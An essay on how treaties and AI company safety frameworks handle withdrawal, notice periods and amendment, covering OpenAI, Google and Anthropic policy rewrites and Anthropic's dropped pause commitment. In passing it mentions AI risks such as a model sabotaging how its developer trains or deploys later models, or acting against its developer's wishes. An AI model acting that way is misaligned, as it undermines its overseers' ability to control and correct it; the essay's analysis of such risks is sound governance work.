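If notice protects the parties that stay, states should prefer treaties with long notice periods, at least where members are tempted to free-ride. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) tested this on 619 environmental agreements. About 34% required exactly twelve months' notice, just over a quarter required less, and about 36% set no notice period. Only about 2% (roughly a dozen treaties) required more than twelve months.

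Their statistical model treats states and treaties as a network that grows one signature at a time. It estimates how each feature of a treaty changes the odds that a state will sign, controlling for the treaty's popularity, subject and obligations. Between 2004 and 2014, compared with a treaty requiring exactly twelve months' notice, the odds were more than ten times as high for one requiring longer notice and about a sixth as high for one requiring less. States also tended to avoid treaties with sanctions, so strictness in general doesn't seem to have attracted them.

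These effects are large but may not be reliable. In data from the previous decade, states were less likely to sign treaties that required more than twelve months' notice. Since there are so few of these treaties, a handful of popular or unpopular ones could have produced either result.

States were also more likely to accept notice periods they had accepted before. A state that had signed four treaties with a given notice period had roughly twice the odds of signing another as a state that had signed only one. Peacock and colleagues suggest that officials like to confirm their past choices or grow used to certain wording. An AI pledge might therefore attract more signatures with a standard twelve-month clause than with a cleverer but unfamiliar one.

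Huikuri and Shim used 2,536 investment treaties to study which governments seek long commitments. In these treaties, two governments promise to treat each other's investors fairly. A government whose firms invest abroad wants to lock in the country that receives the money, but the terms bind both equally. Commitment periods were longer when the receiving country was less democratic, but only if the investing country was a democracy. Huikuri and Shim argue that democracies expect their own policies to change, so they give up flexibility only when they distrust the other side. AI developers would face the same dilemma, because a company that wanted its least trusted rival to wait a long time before leaving a commitment would have to accept the same wait itself.

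### What notice changed in practice

The table gives the terms and dates of five treaty exits.

| Exit | Notice required | Reasons required | Notice given | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | six months | yes | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 |
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | three months | yes | 12 March 1993, resumed 10 January 2003 | 11 January 2003, by its own account |
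| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | six months | yes | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 |
| United States, Paris Agreement (first exit) | one year, after a three-year minimum stay | no | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, landmine ban | six months, or longer in wartime | yes | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |

The Paris Agreement benefited most from its exit terms, partly by luck. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the minimum stay and the notice period delayed the exit until the day after the 2020 election. President Biden won that election and rejoined, so the country was absent for only 107 days. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit terms "essentially muted the real impact" of the withdrawal. Their conclusion fits US membership better than US conduct, because Trump had said in his announcement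 that the United States would stop implementing the agreement that same day. The minimum stay had already passed when he gave notice again in January 2025, so the second exit took one year, and no presidential election fell within it.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Russian defences against long-range missiles. Either side could leave if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to name the events, but it alone judged whether they qualified. When the United States gave notice, President Bush cited the danger that hostile states and terrorists would acquire missiles and weapons of mass destruction. President Putin called the decision a mistake, but Russia had no means of challenging the reasons. The six-month notice period was still useful. In May 2002, three weeks before the exit took effect, the two governments signed a new treaty to reduce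 their deployed nuclear warheads. Two days after the exit, the United States broke ground in Alaska on silos for missile interceptors.

The notice period was less effective for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of deploying such a missile. It suspended its own obligations on the day it gave notice, and Russia then did the same. Neither government therefore considered itself bound during the six-month notice period, when the treaty was supposed to remain in force, although the United States didn't test a missile of the banned type until sixteen days after its withdrawal took effect.

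North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993. It objected to American military exercises with South Korea and to a demand by international inspectors to see two undeclared sites. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, in return for assurances against the threat or use of force. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors. Notice changed the outcome because the United States could do something about the stated reasons. A company leaving an AI pledge could likewise name the rival or event that prompted its decision and say what would persuade it to stay.

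North Korea had suspended its notice without cancelling it. In January 2003 it announced that only one day of the three-month notice period remained and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. A drafter could prevent this with a sentence that requires a full new notice period after any suspension.

Helfer describes another weakness in the same treaty. A state can build a civilian nuclear programme with the help that membership brings, then leave at 90 days' notice and use the programme to make weapons. The United States accused North Korea of having violated the treaty for years before it withdrew.

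The landmine ban requires a withdrawing state to give a "full explanation" of its reasons but sets no standard for them. The three Baltic states, Finland and Poland gave notice in the summer of 2025, all citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined the ban. Their parliaments had voted beforehand, and none of the five reversed its decision in the following six months. The notice period did delay any production or stockpiling of mines until the winter.

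The ban's wartime rule may also have encouraged them to leave when they did. If a state is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. This protects the ban when armies are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a nervous government a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine was already at war, so it couldn't leave until the war ended. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead, although the text doesn't provide for that, much as Russia had done with New START. If an AI pledge barred exit during an emergency, companies that feared one might likewise leave early.

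Twitter withdrew from the European Union's voluntary code of practice on disinformation without a waiting period. It had signed the code in June 2022. In February 2023, the European Commission criticised the company's first progress report as less detailed than those of other platforms. The next report was due in July, but on 26 May the European commissioner Thierry Breton announced that Twitter had left, and the company gave no public explanation.

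Breton added that the company's obligations remained, because the EU's Digital Services Act would bind the largest platforms from 25 August. In December 2023 the Commission opened a formal investigation of the company, by then called X, partly over its measures against information manipulation. The law therefore kept the company under obligation after it left the code, as a clause on lasting duties would in a treaty. Even three months' notice would have kept Twitter in the code until the new rules applied. An AI company that abandoned the Seoul commitments today would similarly still have legal duties if it were large enough to fall under California's Senate Bill 53.

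### A state that leaves without its chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training AI models with more than a set amount of computation. Its withdrawal clause has the same "extraordinary events" test as the arms control treaties and requires twelve months' notice. Unlike those treaties, it doesn't require the departing state to say what the events were.

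During the twelve months, the withdrawing state must give up its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or permanently disable them. After it left, other countries could still take "Protective Actions" against it, ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

Such terms would stop a state from using its years of membership to prepare for withdrawal, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. But they also remove most of the appeal of leaving lawfully. A state that wanted to build more advanced AI would have to surrender the means of doing so, and would still risk an attack if it tried. It might do better to keep its chips and break the treaty, which is the usual danger when leaving is too hard.

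Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea, and they mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. One is to build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Another is for the United States and China to install switches that would let each permanently disable the other's chips. Neither measure would depend on the departing state's cooperation. But a government that doubts its rival will obey the treaty may be even less willing to let that rival switch off its data centres.

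### How much notice is enough?

The right length of notice for an AI pledge depends on how quickly the departing company could use its freedom and how quickly everyone else could respond. Suppose the others need R months to prepare, whether by strengthening their defences, renegotiating the pledge or getting a law passed. The departing company needs L months to train and release a forbidden model. If the pledge covers training, and the company obeys it throughout N months of notice, the model arrives N + L months after the announcement. The others are ready in time if

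N ≥ R − L

If the pledge covers only release, the company may already have a finished model when it gives notice, so the notice period N must be at least R. If R is 12 months and L is 4, the first pledge needs 8 months' notice and the second needs 12.

There is also an upper limit, because the company can leave without notice. Let g be what each month of waiting costs it, and P what it would lose in penalties, benefits and reputation by walking out at once. It will serve its notice only if

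N ≤ P / g

If g is $0.5 billion and P is $3 billion, the company will wait at most six months, and neither pledge has a workable notice period. These figures are invented, but faster AI progress would make both limits worse. If L falls to two months and g doubles, the first pledge needs ten months' notice, but the company will wait only three.

Shortening the response time would therefore help more than lengthening the notice period. Companies and governments could agree in advance on what happens when a company gives notice. For example, an outside evaluator could examine the company's next model, and regulators could meet within a month. In the original example, cutting R from 12 months to 9 would reduce the notice needed for the first pledge to five months, which the company would be willing to serve.

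The draft superintelligence treaty works mainly by increasing L, since a state with no chips and no way to make them would need years to train a frontier model. A milder version for companies could borrow from investment treaties. A treaty based on the 2004 American model can't be ended in its first ten years, and it protects existing investments for ten years after it ends. Similarly, after a company withdraws, an AI pledge could still cover every model the company trained as a member. The company would then gain nothing by preparing a forbidden model during its notice period. Enforcing this would require a reliable record of when training began, and a rule for new models that are really old ones with a little extra training.

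Notice also matters more when the leading company withdraws than when a trailing one does. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If a company that far behind left a pact without notice, the leaders would still have some time to respond before it caught up, but they would have no such time if the company in front left. A pact could require the longest notice from whichever company is ahead, but that company would lose the most by waiting and would be in the best position to refuse.

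## Rewriting a pledge instead of leaving it

An AI company that finds its own safety framework too demanding seldom needs an escape clause or a withdrawal notice, because it can rewrite the framework. OpenAI has to meet four conditions before it can use its competitor clause, but its chief executive alone can decide to delete the clause or the safeguard it applies to. An internal committee normally reviews the proposal first, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the leadership decide without the committee. The board can reverse the decision, but its approval isn't required.

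States can't rewrite treaties this way. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment to a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't accepted it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. Trade law is more flexible. A WTO member that wants to raise a promised tariff permanently must first negotiate compensation with the main exporting members affected. If the talks fail, it can raise the tariff anyway, but those members can then withdraw concessions of similar value. The original GATT rules treated temporary escape in much the same way.

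A well-designed escape clause can fail if amending the pledge is too easy. In the earlier example of two AI companies, a clause with a price of 5 made their pact worth 14.5 to each. Suppose that either company can also suspend its pledge for one period by rewriting its framework, and that the bad publicity causes it a loss of 1. Neither company would then pay 5 to use the clause. If k is the price of the clause and m is the loss from amending, a company that suspends its pledge gives up only the smaller of the two, min(k, m). Both companies would therefore rewrite in every period, and the pact would be worth −6 to each, which is worse than having no pact. The loss m also depends on whether anybody notices, so if outsiders spot only half of all edits, the expected loss from an edit is half as large.

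### Google's ban on weapons

Google's pledge on weapons followed staff protests in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some employees resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of principles that included the pledge. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) linked the principles to months of debate inside the company.

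In the principles, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would "not design or deploy". They included weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". Google called the principles "concrete standards" but also promised to adapt its approach as it learned. It set no procedure for doing so. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Pichai also hadn't specified how anyone would hold the company to the principles.

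Google deleted the list on 4 February 2025 without advance notice. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and international law (SiliconANGLE, 2025). TheWrap's *Google Removes Promise Not to Pursue AI Applications for Weapons and Surveillance* describes an archived copy showing that the old list was still online on 30 January. Google also added a note to the 2018 post that directs readers to the new principles.

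The announcement, Google's *Responsible AI*, appeared in a post about the company's annual responsibility report. It introduces three new "tenets" and never mentions weapons or surveillance. Google's reasons were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies now had their own principles, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. The last reason comes closest to explaining why a company might want to drop a ban on weapons, but Google did not state that connection.

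The rewrite also made more of Google's decisions depend on weighing benefits against risks. In 2018, Google said it would proceed where the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks, but it ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. In 2025 it kept a similar test but dropped the ban, so a weapons project could now pass the test. Google (2026) said the change reflected "our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks", an explanation that would fit almost any edit.

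In the spring of 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", as OpenAI and xAI had already done. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter of protest after news of the likely deal leaked, and that this time management didn't give way. The old pledge might not have prevented the deal, because Gemini's principal purpose isn't to injure people and the 2018 principles explicitly allowed other military work. But employees who opposed the contract could no longer argue that it broke a written ban. Google still turns down some projects. According to The Next Web, it left a $100 million drone-swarm contest in February 2026 after an internal ethics review.

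### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion. A model would score High if its output could persuade people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI promised not to release any model that still scored High after safeguards. The framework ended with two examples of how OpenAI would handle a dangerous model, the first of which scored High in persuasion.

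By April 2025 OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium for persuasion, one level below the limit, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That month OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI published the new text the day it was finished, with a list of changes that included the removal. It was more open about the change than Google had been two months earlier, but gave no more advance notice.

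OpenAI's main reason was that persuasion didn't meet its new criteria for tracked risks, which had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI also said that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. "Severe" meant death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the 2023 framework, which did track persuasion, had used a similar standard of hundreds of billions in damage, or serious harm or death to "many individuals". OpenAI had therefore once thought that persuasion could be catastrophic on that scale, and it didn't explain why it had changed its mind.

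An AI safety researcher from outside the company gave Goldman and Kahn a better argument, that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than, say, help with a biological weapon. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. They could both be right, in which case monitoring after release is sensible but can't replace a rule that would have held a model back.

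The rewrite also made later rewrites easier. The 2023 text required staff who proposed a change to the framework to summarise the evidence for and against it. The 2025 text requires only that the committee review the proposal and make a recommendation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (versions given extra training for a particular purpose). He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad it had updated the framework at all. In its list of changes, OpenAI mentioned on this point only that it would consider a range of techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so readers had to find the dropped requirement themselves.

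Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's published policies as "harmful manipulation", one of the risks listed in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI published the framework in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. But it calls its approach exploratory and defines no level of manipulative ability at which it would hold a model back. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a danger threshold for manipulation, so a developer can evidently write one, even if manipulation is hard to measure.

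### An edit that outsiders noticed

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, which set out what customers may do with its models, banned "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. On 10 January, OpenAI published a new version that removed the ban on military use. It prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said the rewrite was intended to make the policies clearer and more readable.

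The news site The Intercept reported the deletion two days later, and OpenAI then explained it more fully. The company said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as developing cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but that the old wording had left unclear whether such work was allowed. That was a reasonable case for narrowing the ban, and OpenAI could have made it on 10 January. By December 2024 the company had partnered with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones.

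Calling a change a clarification makes people less likely to compare the two versions. Anthropic also described its April 2026 revision as mostly clarification, but its changelog identified the substantive change, a revised threshold for automated AI research, so readers could judge that description for themselves. Without such a list, readers depend on archived copies and on someone checking for changes, as Stelling and colleagues did when xAI dropped its promise of outside testing.

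### A promise left unchanged and apparently unkept

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, called Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had at times been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

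OpenAI never announced a change or gave reasons for one. It may not have broken the promise, because the four years end in July 2027 and OpenAI never published a method for counting the 20% or deciding which research qualified. Its computing power has also grown so much that a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 is now a small share of the total. OpenAI might meet the literal terms by counting other teams' safety work, but the team plainly didn't get the resources its members expected.

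Outsiders can at least compare a rewritten pledge with the original, but an unkept promise leaves them no second version to check. In this case, the public learned of the problem only after ten months, when people left and started talking about it.

### Who can change the rules now

The table gives the amendment rules in the latest versions of four company frameworks.

| | Who decides | When the company must publish a change | Reasons required |
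|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) | board, after consulting the company's trust | on or before the day it takes effect | no, but it must record the differences |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) | chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal committee | no deadline | no |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | legal department runs the process; material changes go to two boards or their committees for oversight | within 30 days of a material change | yes, for material changes |
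| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) | unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review the new version | no deadline | no |

None of these rules requires a company to publish a change before it takes effect or to get agreement from anyone outside the company. OpenAI has 30 days after an update to publish it, so it could weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and then publish the change. Laws may require faster disclosure than the companies' own rules do.

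Anthropic has the strictest rule, but it can still weaken a safeguard shortly before that safeguard would apply. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its security standard for dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by that standard. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected the risk. That may be correct, but outsiders had about a week to examine the argument before Anthropic released the model.

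### Why companies need to be able to revise

A company writes a safety framework before it knows what its future models will be able to do, so some of the details will be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required full testing every three months. The company extended this to six months in 2024 because its teams were spending their time repeating tests instead of improving them. OpenAI originally measured safeguards by rerunning its tests of dangerous abilities on the protected model, but it came to regard this method as flawed and replaced it in 2025. If these changes had needed approval from rivals or governments, both companies might have had to keep running tests they no longer believed in, or quietly stopped.

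A rewrite can also improve a framework in some ways while weakening it in others. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 text clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. It also welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that the text wasn't much of a commitment.

These arguments are strongest for test methods and technical thresholds. They don't show that a company should be free to drop a promise because keeping it has become burdensome, the situation an escape clause is supposed to govern. Treaties often have separate rules for the two kinds of change. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can make technical changes to its annexes without a vote if the treaty's executive council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. An AI company could similarly let its safety staff update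 tests quickly while protecting the rules on when it must withhold a model. It would also have to protect the definitions those rules depend on. Anthropic's duties to delay, for example, depend on what counts as a "highly capable" model.

### Making a pledge harder to weaken

The least demanding remedy is advance notice. If a company had to publish a draft 60 days before adopting it, with every change marked, an edit like OpenAI's on military use would be hard to present as a tidier version of the old text. Employees would also have time to organise. Google's staff learned of the 2026 Pentagon deal from a leak, and their letter reached Pichai only a day before the company signed. But notice gives nobody the power to stop a change, and a determined company would still adopt the draft after the 60 days.

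A *delay before weakening changes take effect* would do more, because it makes rewriting useless in a temporary crisis. Suppose a company's funding trouble will last three months and any weaker rule takes effect only after six. Rewriting wouldn't help in time, so the company would have to use its escape clause and accept the penalty for using it. If the trouble turned out to be permanent, it could use the clause for six months and then operate under the new text. Companies would thus use the escape clause for temporary shocks and amendment for permanent ones. In the two-company example, a delay of one period would also let the other company match a weaker pledge on the day it took effect, so the company that rewrote first would gain no head start.

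The delay has to apply to the amendment rule as well, or the company could remove the delay and then immediately remove the safeguard. The old rule should also continue to apply to any model already in training when the company publishes the change. Otherwise the company could hold a trained model until the weaker rule took effect, which would be easy if the model wasn't yet ready for release.

*Outside consent* is the strongest remedy in principle. Anthropic's trust already has to approve the company's choice of outside reviewers, so giving it a veto over weaker rules would be a modest extension. But the trust gets most of its information about Anthropic's models from Anthropic, so it would have difficulty telling a necessary change from a convenient one. Refusing too often might also push the company to break its rules quietly. A milder version would follow the WTO's approach to tariffs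 and let the company overrule the trust but require something in return, such as publishing the trust's objections alongside the new text.

Companies could also make it easier to strengthen a pledge than to weaken it. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, members who can't reach consensus can use a two-thirds vote to adjust the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The new limits bind every member after six months, and members have used this procedure several times to bring phase-out dates forward. Covering a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

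The Paris Agreement is a closer match for AI frameworks, because each country writes its own climate pledge. A country may adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Lawyers disagree about whether this forbids weakening a pledge. In 2020 Brazil weakened its pledge while keeping its target of cutting emissions by 43% from their 2005 level by 2030. It raised its estimate of the 2005 level from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes, so the same 43% cut allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030, up from 1.2 billion. Brazil restored the original limit in 2023 after a change of government. An AI company could similarly weaken its commitment by keeping a danger threshold but changing the test for it.

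Anthropic has a mild rule against weakening its safety roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. It will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because the company can't meet it. The rule depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can't observe, and it doesn't apply to the policy itself.

Someone also has to decide which changes weaken a pledge, and a single rewrite often weakens some parts and strengthens others. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category and stopped tracking nuclear risks as closely, but it also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category. A workable rule would have the company publish each change separately and treat any doubtful one as a weakening. Delaying weaker rules would also be safer than banning them, since a company that can never take back a promise will make fewer of them. With a six-month delay,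 OpenAI could have started tracking self-improvement separately at once, but it would have had to keep testing new models for persuasion until October.

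## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's safety framework contained an escape clause for more than two years, and the company apparently never used it. In February 2026 it instead rewrote the framework and dropped the pause commitment that the clause had qualified. It paused in November even though the commitment was no longer in place. Few companies have left such a full public record of choosing between ways out of a commitment, so the case is good evidence of why a company prefers one to another.

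### What Anthropic promised and what people heard

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with required safeguards. ASL-2 covered the models of that time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for instance, help people make biological weapons. Anthropic would stop developing and deploying a model if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before the model reached that level. Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's description of the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards made the risk acceptable.

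A promise like this works only if the company detects the danger in advance. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective computing power, a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them when it was still a sixfold increase away from the dangerous level. A model that barely passed would therefore be tested again after a fourfold increase, before it reached the sixfold increase that could make it dangerous.

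Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped the policy's requirements would push its own staff to build safeguards faster and that other companies would copy the policy. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments to act. Anthropic already expected that it might be unable to meet the highest levels alone, since they could require protection against hackers working for hostile states, but it hoped that governments would be helping by then.

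The pause commitment therefore depended on a forecast that governments would pass relevant laws. Anthropic could have written that into the policy, for example by promising to publicly revisit the higher safety levels if no such law had passed by a certain date. Readers would then have known what could end the promise. Instead, many thought Anthropic would stop if it had a dangerous model without safeguards, whatever governments did.

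Some of them got that impression from Anthropic's own staff. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about the 2026 rewrite, one commenter recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The commenter said employees had contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and said that outsiders should hold the company to it. By the commenter's account, they had mentioned that Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, but not that the policy depended on what other companies did.

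Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, points out in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if others didn't, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

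### Two adjustments in 2025

Anthropic made the policy less demanding in two places before it abandoned the pause commitment. In March 2025 it split its threshold for automated AI research in two. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Before the split, either ability could have required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. Afterward, only the higher threshold required that security, while the lower one required Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

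The second adjustment came in May, when Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Both revisions reduced what the company would have to do at a threshold it was approaching. Each had technical arguments in its favor, and neither changed the promise to pause. But a pause commitment applies only when required safeguards are missing, so a company can weaken it by loosening the requirements.

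That year, Anthropic also built classifiers to filter out chemical and biological misuse in order to meet ASL-3. Anthropic credits the policy with this work, although a company worried about bioweapons might have done it anyway. In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

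On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed the language that implied it would pause. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, but the stricter safeguards planned for more capable models became recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it would "strive to advance" but did not promise to follow alone. These safeguards included Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model against theft by states.

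Anthropic also replaced its two thresholds for automated research with one. A model would cross it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year, which had been Anthropic's working definition of the higher threshold. Anthropic dropped the lower threshold and the promise of an affirmative case. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. It added sabotage, the risk that a model with access to sensitive systems could manipulate how the company trains or deploys later models.

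In return, Anthropic offered more openness through new Risk Reports, which describe what its models can do, who might misuse them and how, which protections are in place, and how much risk remains. The reports also cover models that only staff use, if those models pose significant extra risks. This matters because a model can be stolen, or can act against its developer's wishes, before it is released to the public. Most of Anthropic's staff can read the unredacted reports, so the company would have trouble publishing a conclusion that its researchers knew to be false.

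The other addition, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly but does not treat the goals as binding. Williams and Freund suggested it could have made firmer promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff working on the goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

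In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a two-part review, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the new policy's most important omission was a requirement that a model must meet before deployment: "You can just release things." Risk Reports don't fill that gap. The old policy made safeguards a condition of release, whereas Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and still defend releasing the model.

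### Why Anthropic didn't use its escape clause

The footnote added in October 2024 might have let Anthropic avoid pausing without formally dropping its pause commitment. Anthropic was willing to meet the footnote's conditions. Williams and Freund saw a bad incentive in relying on the footnote, and the company's own account suggests several other reasons for rewriting the policy instead.

The footnote dealt with careless rivals, but part of Anthropic's problem was that it didn't know how to meet its own standards. RAND describes its highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The footnote gave more relief to a company that was behind than to one that was ahead, because it applied only if a careless rival was at or near the same threshold. If Anthropic got there well before everyone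 else, it couldn't use the footnote to proceed and would have no known way to comply.

Anthropic had also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

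When the evidence was unclear, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, which was practical at ASL-3. At the next level, the same caution could have meant stopping for months without proof that anything was wrong, and it would have been hard to persuade other companies to stop on such unclear evidence.

The old policy also discouraged Anthropic from finding out whether a model had crossed a threshold. Declaring one crossed could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason to interpret doubtful results as reassuring. Pledges generally have this weakness when the company runs the test that triggers its own obligation. Outside testing would reduce the weakness while keeping the obligation. Anthropic instead reduced the obligation, which makes it easier to be honest but also leaves less reason to care what the tests find.

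The remaining reason is that Anthropic thought its circumstances had changed for a long time. It had expected governments to become more concerned as models improved, but in February 2026 it saw a political climate that favoured competitiveness and growth. An escape clause suits a temporary difficulty. Suppose each use of the footnote costs k in embarrassment and effort, and the company expects to need it for every new model. With δ again the weight on the next period, and one model per period, the total is

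k + δk + δ²k + … = k/(1 − δ)

With a δ of 0.8, that is 5k, so a company does better to rewrite the policy once if that is less than five times as hard as using the clause. These quantities can't be measured, but they show how a company might rewrite its policy even if a rewrite is harder than using the clause once.

Karnofsky began pushing for this rewrite in February 2025, a year before Anthropic published it, and said that "we can revise anytime" didn't seem a remotely accurate description of the process. He wanted revision to remain somewhat difficult, but less so than he had found it. His account complicates the idea that a company can change its framework at will, but all the friction he describes was internal, and it delayed the change without giving outsiders any part in it.

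### Would pausing alone have helped?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was still that pausing alone would leave careless developers in the lead. It added that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind.

In a November 2026 comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, RogerDearnaley illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. Suppose advanced AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic stops alone, the chance of a good outcome drops by 20 percentage points, even though a 20% chance of disaster is a very good reason to want everyone to stop.

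The conclusion depends on the gap between the two figures, and every developer has a motive to think itself the safest. It also assumes that a pause wouldn't change what rivals do, but Williams and Freund thought it might. A company that gave up revenue because it considered its own model too dangerous would give a much more credible warning than a report could, and might prompt governments and competitors to act. If a pause raised the rivals' figure from 60% to more than 80%, stopping would be the better choice. Nobody knows whether a pause would have that effect, but the original pledge was partly a bet that it would.

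Anthropic's argument also implies that the company should have been campaigning hard for regulation. If no company can be careful alone, only rules that apply to all of them will solve the problem. Williams and Freund found that Anthropic's efforts in early 2026 fell short of this.

### Broken promise or overdue correction

Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic announced the change before it faced a pause, since it evidently wasn't going to keep the promise. But he argued that the company had still broken promises people relied on. He also thought the change would make it harder for anyone to trust Anthropic, and for AI developers and governments to coordinate.

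Commenters on Karnofsky's post disagreed about what Anthropic had promised. A defender of the old policy said that its text had stated very clearly when the company would pause, and that the possibility of a later revision was a separate matter. A critic replied that Anthropic would only ever have paused if its leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because otherwise they would change the text. On this view, nobody can commit to pausing under condition X while keeping the right to delete that condition. The critic thought Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency.

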